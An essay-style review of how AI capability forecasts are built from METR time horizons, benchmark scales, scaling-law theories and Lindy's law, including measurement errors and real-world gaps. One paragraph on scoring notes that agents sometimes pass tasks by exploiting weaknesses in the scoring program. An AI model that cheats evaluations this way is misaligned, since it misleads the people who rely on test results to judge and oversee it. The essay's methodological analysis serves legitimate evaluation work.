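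One reason to expect this is that people also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI whose reliability falls no faster than theirs could outperform them at every length, and its horizon on this measure would then be infinite. The 50% horizon would not become infinite in this way, because it requires the same success rate however long the task. However, the post leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and says its results are sensitive to which models it includes.

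### Is the exponential in the AI or in the hours?

The ECI's roughly linear rise suggested that METR's trend is exponential mainly because it is measured in time, and Lewis finds the same pattern in METR's own scores. He plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed, without converting it to time, and the chart looked much like METR's logarithmic one. Every six percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so going from 8 hours to 16 took about the same gain in score as going from 8 minutes to 16.

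He suggests that as a task gets harder for someone, the time they need grows exponentially, so a model that improves steadily at harder tasks will appear to improve exponentially when measured in hours of human time. Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for this. They estimated each AI's ability from its record of successes and failures, then rescaled the results without converting them to human time. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996.

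Lewis also objects to treating the horizon as a measure of ability itself. By the figures he uses, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He concedes the example is somewhat unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and horizons that long are hard to measure. On the 80% horizon, the same update added only 40% as much as all earlier progress.

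The objection is a good reason not to say AI is getting exponentially more capable. It matters less for METR's forecast, which concerns when models will complete tasks of a given length. The fitted trend reaches 167 hours on the same date whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's horizons, like the ECI, are calculated without release dates, so the regular growth is a real finding.

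The conversion from ability to hours could still change the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond that. Even if ability keeps rising at the same rate, the horizon could jump if week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard, or appear to level off if difficulty rises steeply after a few days.

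Raw scores have a different problem, saturation. They level off near 100% even if the models are improving faster than ever. A forecaster who reports a plateau or an acceleration should therefore say which scale it appears on and whether it also appears on another.

### What to publish when several curves fit

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a useful example. It backtested eight curves on each of four measures of AI progress, moving the cut-off date forward one observation at a time. Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose forecast error over the six months after each cut-off as its main criterion. This kind of backtesting is closer to real forecasting than Moss's comparison, which mainly shows how well a curve fills gaps in the existing record.

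Epoch AI reported the winning curve and the others that came close. To find these, it dropped small parts of the data one at a time and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials. On three of the four measures, several curves that rise faster than a straight line did well, so Epoch AI declined to give a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the exercise can compare steady growth with faster growth but does little to test Ge and colleagues' hypothesis. A forecaster following this example should include at least one curve that levels off.

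The published forecast should then give a date for each curve that the data don't rule out. With Moss's results, the exponential alone gives a 14-month interval for one-month tasks, from March 2028 to May 2029. The three growing curves together give a 26-month interval, starting in March 2027. For 125-year tasks, the combined interval is more than five years, compared with a little over two for the exponential alone.

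The forecaster also needs to state a probability that progress levels off before AI reaches the forecast capability. Almost all of Moss's curves that keep growing reach one-month tasks by mid-2029, so someone who trusts the rest of the analysis and gives the sigmoid a 20% chance should publish a probability of about 80% that AI reaches them by then. Raising the sigmoid's chance to 40% would lower that forecast to 60%, a much bigger change than switching between the exponential and the quadratic would make. The sigmoid's probability doesn't come from the data, and readers who disagree with it can substitute their own only if the forecaster has published it separately.

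It helps to say in advance what would count for or against each curve. A sigmoid in hours would show up as a doubling time that lengthens over several successive models, and this should appear before the horizon nears its ceiling. A doubling time that stops getting shorter would count against the quadratic. One disappointing model isn't enough to show either, because the newest measurements could be off by about a factor of two.

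## How good must the measurements be?

Errors that change every model's score by the same factor don't change a trend's slope, but even a small error can distort a forecast if it mainly affects the newest models. METR's time horizons have become more vulnerable to this second kind of error because the newest models can do most of METR's tasks.

### How precise is one time horizon?

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR's Alexander Barry tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. METR had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. Barry thinks the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and says it often amounts to a factor of two in each direction.

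A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but this fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference for Opus 4.6 came from the suite's five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. On four of the five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Barry suspects the model is simply good at this type of problem. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

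Both figures lie well within METR's published 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

The human times contain errors too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, usually because too few people had completed them. Barry calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging four timings reduces the factor of three to about 1.65.

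Random errors in the human times don't cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite, because tasks whose times METR overestimated are more likely to end up there. A model that passes an overestimated task gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little. The correction is very rough, because adding as much noise again sometimes made no difference and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%.

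The shape of METR's success curve can also cause a model's estimated horizon to fall when its results improve. When Barry altered the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

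### Errors that bend the trend line

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program had a similar fault. Its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values, made every success curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve moves a strong model's 50% point towards longer tasks and a weak model's towards shorter ones, so the fault raised recent horizons, lowered some early ones and made the trend too steep. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That is minor over six years and ten doublings, but it is about a tenth of the growth over a single year with three doublings.

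Other choices affect old and new models alike. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), METR's Thomas Kwa notes that METR combines several people's times with a geometric mean, and that an ordinary average would be about 25% longer. Switching to the ordinary average would lengthen most horizons by a similar factor, so the doubling time would hardly change. At seven months per doubling, the trend line would reach a given threshold about two months earlier.

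| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Take ordinary averages of human times | Up by roughly 25% where tasks have several timings | Mostly shifts the whole line |
| Remove the regularization penalty | Down by up to 20% for recent models; some weak models rise | Makes the line less steep |
| Cap all tasks at 8 hours | Down by 10 to 15% for recent models, less for older ones | Flattens the recent part |
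| Adjust for errors in human times | Down by 36% for Opus 4.6; little change before Opus 4.5 | Flattens the recent part |
| Use private tasks only | Down by 40% for Opus 4.6; mostly 5 to 10% either way for others | Lowers the last point |

These errors matter most when judging the latest pace of progress. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the following February, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. Using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 instead gives a doubling time of nearly six months, close to METR's long-run trend. Lee (2026) therefore warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

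Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent mistake in estimating them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose METR has overestimated the length of its long tasks by a factor of two. The suite's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so one false doubling would change the long-run slope by about 8%. But on METR's original tasks, the horizon rose by only 2.3 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so the same mistake could account for almost half of that rise.

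Testers must also decide how to score cheating. An agent may pass a task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, and the tester can count that attempt as a success, count it as a failure or discard it. For example, a model might pass half its attempts at eight-hour tasks, including a tenth of all attempts that it passes by cheating. If we estimate its horizon from those tasks alone and assume a success curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the horizon is 8 hours when cheating counts as success, 6.4 hours when those attempts are discarded and 5.3 hours when they count as failures. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the scoring rule also changes the slope of the trend.

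### Changing the test

Testers have to replace tests that models have mastered, and a new version may stretch the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined this problem in METR's move from its original tasks to Time Horizon 1.1. Costa fitted a line to seven models measured on both versions:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

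If b is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. Costa found a b of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so ten doublings on the old scale became about twelve on the new one. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR reported on the new tasks.

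*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the update as confirmation that progress had sped up from 2024. The new scale may well be better, but a change of scale isn't a new observation of faster progress.

Seven models are also too few to link the two versions precisely. Costa calculated that seven would reliably detect a stretch of about 25%, but that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31. His regression ignores errors in the old horizons, which would tend to make b too low. A tester planning a new version could reduce the problem by running a broad range of weak and strong models on both sets of tasks, if the older models were still available.

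The answer can also depend on the units. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 in raw percentages, 1.98 in logarithms of the scores and 0.98 on the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A forecaster could therefore use the same twelve scores to conclude either that MMLU-Pro preserves the old trend or that it doubles the slope.

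Faults in a test can distort a trend even when the same test is used throughout. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59% of those problems, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. They make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly could still score as low as 84%, and scores could level off while models kept improving. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a late rise in scores could come from leaked problems rather than a gain in ability.

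A stable, sound test can still have an uneven scale. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. When they tested both methods on families of tasks left out of the fit, the spline predicted success better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals, but the strongest models' results hardly changed.

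The models most affected are from the GPT-4 era, in the middle of the record, so the uneven scale affects estimates of how fast AI improved in 2023 and 2024 more than it affects the slope since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian point out that if difficulty is also uneven among longer tasks, METR's usual straight-line formula won't reveal it.

### How much rests on METR?

Plotting time horizons against training compute instead of release dates would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of other changes over the same years. Costa looked for both numbers in a selection of 62 AI systems and found them for only seven. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

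Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record (73%) came from one source, METR's Time Horizon 1.1. He measured this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the sources' shares, and got 0.54, the same as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. Those 52 results share one set of tasks, one way of timing people and one statistical method, so a fault in any of these would affect all of them.

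The 73% figure describes the systems Costa selected, not AI testing as a whole. He chose them partly for an attempted study of compute and capability, and says the record is not a census. Epoch AI's 41-benchmark index is a partial check on METR and has also risen steadily. But no other organisation has a comparable series of time horizons, so nobody can estimate the bias in METR's series by comparing it with another.

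### From software tests to other work

A precise horizon on METR's suite may still be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Kwa reports that when METR applied its method elsewhere, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those in visual computer use, where a model operates software by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor perception was one cause. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or a lag of three to four years if horizons for computer use and software work both double every seven months.

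In some fields the method does not work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that, on video-understanding tasks, the time humans needed hardly predicted whether models succeeded. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Kwa had expected price to be a decent stand-in for the hours an engineer would need, and doesn't know why it isn't. If models fail short tasks about as often as long ones, the length at which they succeed half the time is not a useful summary of their ability.

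METR's own tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR scores each task on 16 "messiness" factors, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. The same paper describes an effect in the opposite direction. METR pays its human testers a bonus for beating everyone else's time, which lowers the recorded times and makes the models' horizons look shorter.

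In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an employee's work, but they are weaker objections to the slope, which stays the same if contrived tasks inflate every model's horizon by the same factor.

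The measured slope will be too steep to represent real-world progress if models' advantage on tidy tasks grows over time. Kwa says this could happen because developers can use any automatically gradable task for reinforcement learning, and they train extensively on such tasks. METR also needs automatic grading, so its tests resemble the tasks models practice most. Kwa says that avoiding any overestimate of real-world performance would essentially require METR to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

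### METR's November 2026 update

METR addressed part of this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially on the updated suite, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding. Newsroom America says the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023, but the first paper gave seven months.

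METR also tested judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

These results show that success on checkable tasks doesn't guarantee success on work that needs judgment, but they don't show how fast judgment is improving. If every model scores zero for useful evaluations, a forecaster has no trend to extend, even if the models are getting steadily closer to a useful design. Grading arguments is more promising for measuring a trend, because models can be partly right and testers can compare them with people.

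METR had given a similar warning earlier that month about its study of progress at Anthropic. It said the company's capability index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with figures AI companies have published about their own staff's use of agents. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more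 slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extended trend would predict.

A large part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for people new to a project. Naam says that experts could be up to ten times faster. If they were ten times faster, the remaining gaps would be 3.3-fold at OpenAI and about fourfold at Google. Naam acknowledges this explanation but considers the total gap too large for it to explain.

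The 80% threshold adds uncertainty. Barry found that using other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Jonas Moss's reanalysis changed them by about a factor of ten by allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR also didn't measure the long horizons in Naam's comparison. They come from a rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling, applied to models stronger than most of those the rule was based on. The comparison is therefore a fair test of people who make such projections, but we can't tell from it how the same models would have done on METR's tasks.

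OpenAI's own summary of its data is more favourable. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough horizons if we treat every task in the shorter group as taking 2.8 hours and every task in the longer group as taking 5.7 hours.

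| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's doubling times for the periods since 2019 and since 2023. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Naam and OpenAI could both be right if agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones. However, Witkin notes that the two horizons have improved at similar rates on METR's tasks.

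The 80% figures in the table are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about 10 minutes. Naam's claim about slow growth at 80% needs direct evidence from short tasks, and that evidence comes from one company over a few months. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether its gap is growing.

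### A constant gap or a widening one?

If real-work horizons are always 33 times shorter than projected ones, they are five doublings behind. With a doubling time of 131 days, a forecaster can correct for this by making every forecast date 1.8 years later. But if real-work horizons also take twice as long to double, the 33-fold gap grows to about 230-fold after two years, and the delay is longer for later forecast dates.

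Records of real work are a poor guide to which of these is happening, because people change what they ask AI to do. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With equal numbers of each, overall success would be 52%. If researchers came to trust the agents more and made 70% of the tasks coding ones, it would fall to 41% with no change in ability. A shift towards easier work would likewise raise the success rate without any improvement in ability. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports similar variation across broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

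To learn whether the gap between models' performance on METR's tasks and on real work is constant or widening, researchers would need to test several generations of models on both METR's tasks and a fixed sample of real work, with the same judges and the same rules for estimating human time. Until someone collects such data, a forecaster who extends METR's trend to real jobs should give one date that assumes a constant gap and another that assumes real-world ability grows more slowly.

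## Does a forecaster need to know why a trend holds?

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what causes it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss even though no theory at the time could explain the size of a language model's scaling exponent. Knowing the cause matters more for predicting when a trend will end or what would change its pace, because a curve fitted to past data often shows neither.

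### Causes that fix a ceiling

If a disease's total cases double every three days, starting from one, 64 people will have caught it after 18 days, and the count will look much the same in a town of 10,000 as in a city of 10 million. A forecaster who knows the population can work out on day 18 that the town has room for only about seven more doublings and the city for about 17. No curve fitted to those 18 days can show this. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander adds that it also helps to know how fast the disease spreads and how likely patients are to be cured.

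For the airspeed record, Alexander suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the top speed of ramjets, the last type of engine in the series, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop a successor. A forecaster needed to know both. Someone who had correctly calculated the top speed of propeller aircraft would still have been wrong about the record, because jets replaced them.

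AI forecasters understand some causes better than others. They know how data centres work and what they cost, as Alexander points out. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and they don't know why scaling laws work or whether those laws might stop working.

### Lindy's law and Gott's argument

Alexander recommends Lindy's law to anyone who distrusts all models of AI progress. The law takes a trend's age as the best guess at how much longer it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument that leads to the same rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). He assumed that people observe a thing at no special moment in its life, so the share of its life that has already passed, r, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

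If a trend is a years old, its whole life is a ÷ r, and the time still to come is a × (1 − r) ÷ r. That is more than x times its age whenever r is less than 1 ÷ (1 + x), so:

chance that the time to come exceeds x × the age = 1 ÷ (1 + x)

The median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it already has, since the chance of it lasting at least that long is one half. Leaving out 2.5% at each end gives a 95% interval for the remaining time, from 1/39 of the trend's present age to 39 times that age. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) applied this rule to human spaceflight, which was then about 45 years old, and got an interval of 14 months to 1,755 years.

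Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years. He assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend lasts longer than t years falls as a power of t. He doesn't give the power, but a power of 1 reproduces his figure. The chance that a seven-year-old trend reaches nine years is then 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. Gott's formula gives the same answer with x = 2/7.

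With that power, however, the average remaining life is infinite, because very long durations are too likely. Alexander first says Lindy's law describes how long a process continues "on average", and only later calls it a median. If the average remaining life is seven years, the power must be 2. The chance of ending within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life is only 2.9 years. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

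The answer also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses and when it began. The table uses Gott's formula.

| What counts as the trend | Start | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in METR's time horizons | 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Alexander's "scaling era" | 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Progress since GPT-1, by Alexander's dating | 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
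| Exponential growth in components per chip | 1965 | 61 years | 3% |

These chances are consistent, since the recent speed-up in time horizons could end while the older trend continued. But a forecaster who wants a high or low number can usually find a trend that gives it. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. He also applies the law to any change in a trend's shape, so the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up.

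Gott tested his 95% interval on all 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. In *Space Longevity*, he reports a success rate of 94.55%, or 295 of 312, with one case undecided. The date had nothing to do with most of the leaders' careers, so it was reasonable to assume that he was not observing them at a special time. AI forecasters, by contrast, choose a trend because it is striking, and often write about it because they already suspect a change.

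The test also shows how imprecise the rule is. For a leader who has been in office for two years, the interval runs from 19 days to 78 years, and anyone who knows the date of the next election can do better. Gott's formula works only for a forecaster with no idea how long such things usually last. We don't expect a 60-year-old to live another 60 years, because we know roughly how long people live. Similarly, a forecaster who knows something about the supply of chips or training data should use that knowledge.

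### Induction, deduction and judgment

In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor identify three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic. They think none of them can justify an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction.

An inductive forecast relies on similar past cases, as when an insurer uses the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no such cases exist for extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which people have proposed as comparisons, provide no evidence about whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent AI.

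A deductive forecast follows from a model of how the world works. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no reliable model exists. Some forecasters assume, for example, that a general AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions tenuous.

A subjective forecast relies on someone's judgment, which arguably still rests on inductive or deductive reasoning that the forecaster doesn't have to explain. Such forecasts also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A good record on other questions adds little credibility. If a forecaster knew every true probability but never reported one below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that they were worse than a perfect forecaster, even under a scoring rule that heavily punishes confident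 mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because forecasters can build up a meaningful track record. They still worry that a milestone precise enough to check may not mean much. They agreed with a 96% forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined this as performance on graduate exams.

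Their argument about induction still applies to capability trends. They say induction's accuracy depends on how closely the process behind the future event resembles the process behind the past ones. METR's record is inductive evidence about 2029 only if the causes of progress until then resemble those since 2019, and a forecaster needs some knowledge of the causes to judge whether they do.

Asteroid impacts are an example of induction and deduction working together. Astronomers have data on thousands of small impacts and extrapolate to large ones that nobody has observed. Physics then helps them estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The extrapolation resembles a scaling law, but asteroid impacts, unlike AI progress, don't depend on what companies and governments decide.

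### Why might loss follow a power law?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for scaling laws, and each can predict the same kind of curve for a different reason. A good power-law fit therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. An explanation is most useful to a forecaster if it predicts the exponent or the limit before anyone has measured the trend.

**The dimension of the data.** Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that data vary in fewer ways than their raw size suggests. Photographs of one face may have a million pixels but differ mainly in lighting and the angle of the head, which would be roughly two or three dimensions. Mathematicians call the surface on which such data lie a manifold. In this theory, a model with N parameters divides a manifold of d dimensions into about N regions of width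 s, and makes a simple straight-line approximation in each:

N ∝ s^(−d), error ∝ s², loss ∝ error² ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent for model size should therefore be about 4/d. Halving the width of the regions cuts the loss to a sixteenth, but requires four times as many parameters in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 50.

The formula worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks, where the researchers could control the number of dimensions. It worked less well for language. Kaplan's measured exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 inside a small GPT-2 model. With 90 dimensions, the predicted exponent is 0.044, so ten times the parameters would reduce the loss by 10% instead of the observed 16%. This doesn't refute the theory, which strictly gives only a minimum for the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan also found 50 to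 80 dimensions in the model's first attention layer, which would have matched the measured exponent, but they decided that the figure from this layer was not reliable.

The theory also implies that the power law ends when the loss reaches the unavoidable randomness in the data. More dimensions postpone that point, which could explain why the trend for language models has held over so many orders of magnitude. The theory doesn't predict at what size the trend for language will end.

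Bahri, Dyer and colleagues showed in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) that the exponent also depends on what limits the model's performance. When model size is the bottleneck, the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, much as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. When the amount of data is the bottleneck and the developer keeps widening the model, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the data. A forecaster who knows which bottleneck applies therefore has some warning of when a fitted exponent will stop applying.

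*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a model learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, starting with those it needs most often. The skill ranked k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). After a model has learned n skills, the total frequency of all the rarer ones is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the removable loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the model's parameter count.

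This would explain how individual abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this pattern with an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the total loss followed a power law.

The evidence from real language models is much less precise. The measured loss exponent, α, was 0.083, which implied that skill frequencies should fall with a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 predictions by a small model into groups that seemed to use the same skill, and the group sizes gave a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That agrees with the theory, but it allows any α between about 0.04 and 0.44. Over that range, ten times the parameters could reduce the removable loss by anything from 9% to 64%.

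The theory makes a sharper prediction about training data, whose exponent should be α ÷ (1 + α). For the published Chinchilla law, this gives 0.25, reasonably close to the fitted 0.28. For the corrected law, it gives 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

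Michaud and colleagues suggest that their theory could also help forecast abilities. If one skill is half as common in the training text as another, a model should need about twice as much text to learn it. To use this, a forecaster would have to estimate, before any model has the skill, how often it would help predict the text.

A language model represents each token as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions is the model's width. In three dimensions, only three directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. Language models represent tens of thousands of tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

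When many directions share the space, their average squared overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/width for geometric reasons. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, predict that the part of the loss due to model size shrinks at the same rate, giving an exponent of 1 for a wide range of data. They measured an exponent of 0.91 in four families of open models and calculated 0.88 for Chinchilla.

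Here the exponent comes from geometry, before anyone trains a model. But developers usually plan in parameters, and the number of parameters depends on a model's depth as well as its width. Liu and colleagues say they can't predict the exponent for model size because they don't know how loss depends on depth. They expect depth to matter more above about 70 billion parameters, because developers have enlarged models beyond that size mainly by making them deeper. Forecasters can therefore look for a change in the trend above that size.

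*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) came closest to calculating an exponent in advance. Words that are far apart in a text are only weakly related, and a model needs more training data to detect weaker relations, so additional data lets it use words further back. The exponent for data should be γ ÷ (2β), where β measures how quickly the relations weaken with distance and γ measures how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as the model uses more context.

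For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, this gives 0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88), or 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, it gives 0.141. The loss curves of small models agreed well with both predictions, with no constants adjusted to make them match. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to train models on large samples of each collection to measure γ, so the predictions didn't come from the text alone. They also tested the theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models use contexts of over 100,000.

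None of these theories predicts the irreducible loss of ordinary text, so forecasters have to estimate it from a fitted curve. The two versions of the Chinchilla law give different values for it.

### Why do agents fail at longer tasks?

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A longer task has more steps, and any of them could end the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, an agent's success rate falls in the same way as a radioactive material decays:

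chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares this with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a one-hour horizon, using the slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
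|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Chance of completing an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 11% |

A forecaster can also use Ord's model to estimate how long reliable performance will take. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon follows more than three and a half years after the 50% horizon.

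The measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is larger than Ord predicted. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so they would take 14 to 18 months to reach the current length of 50% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that in 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

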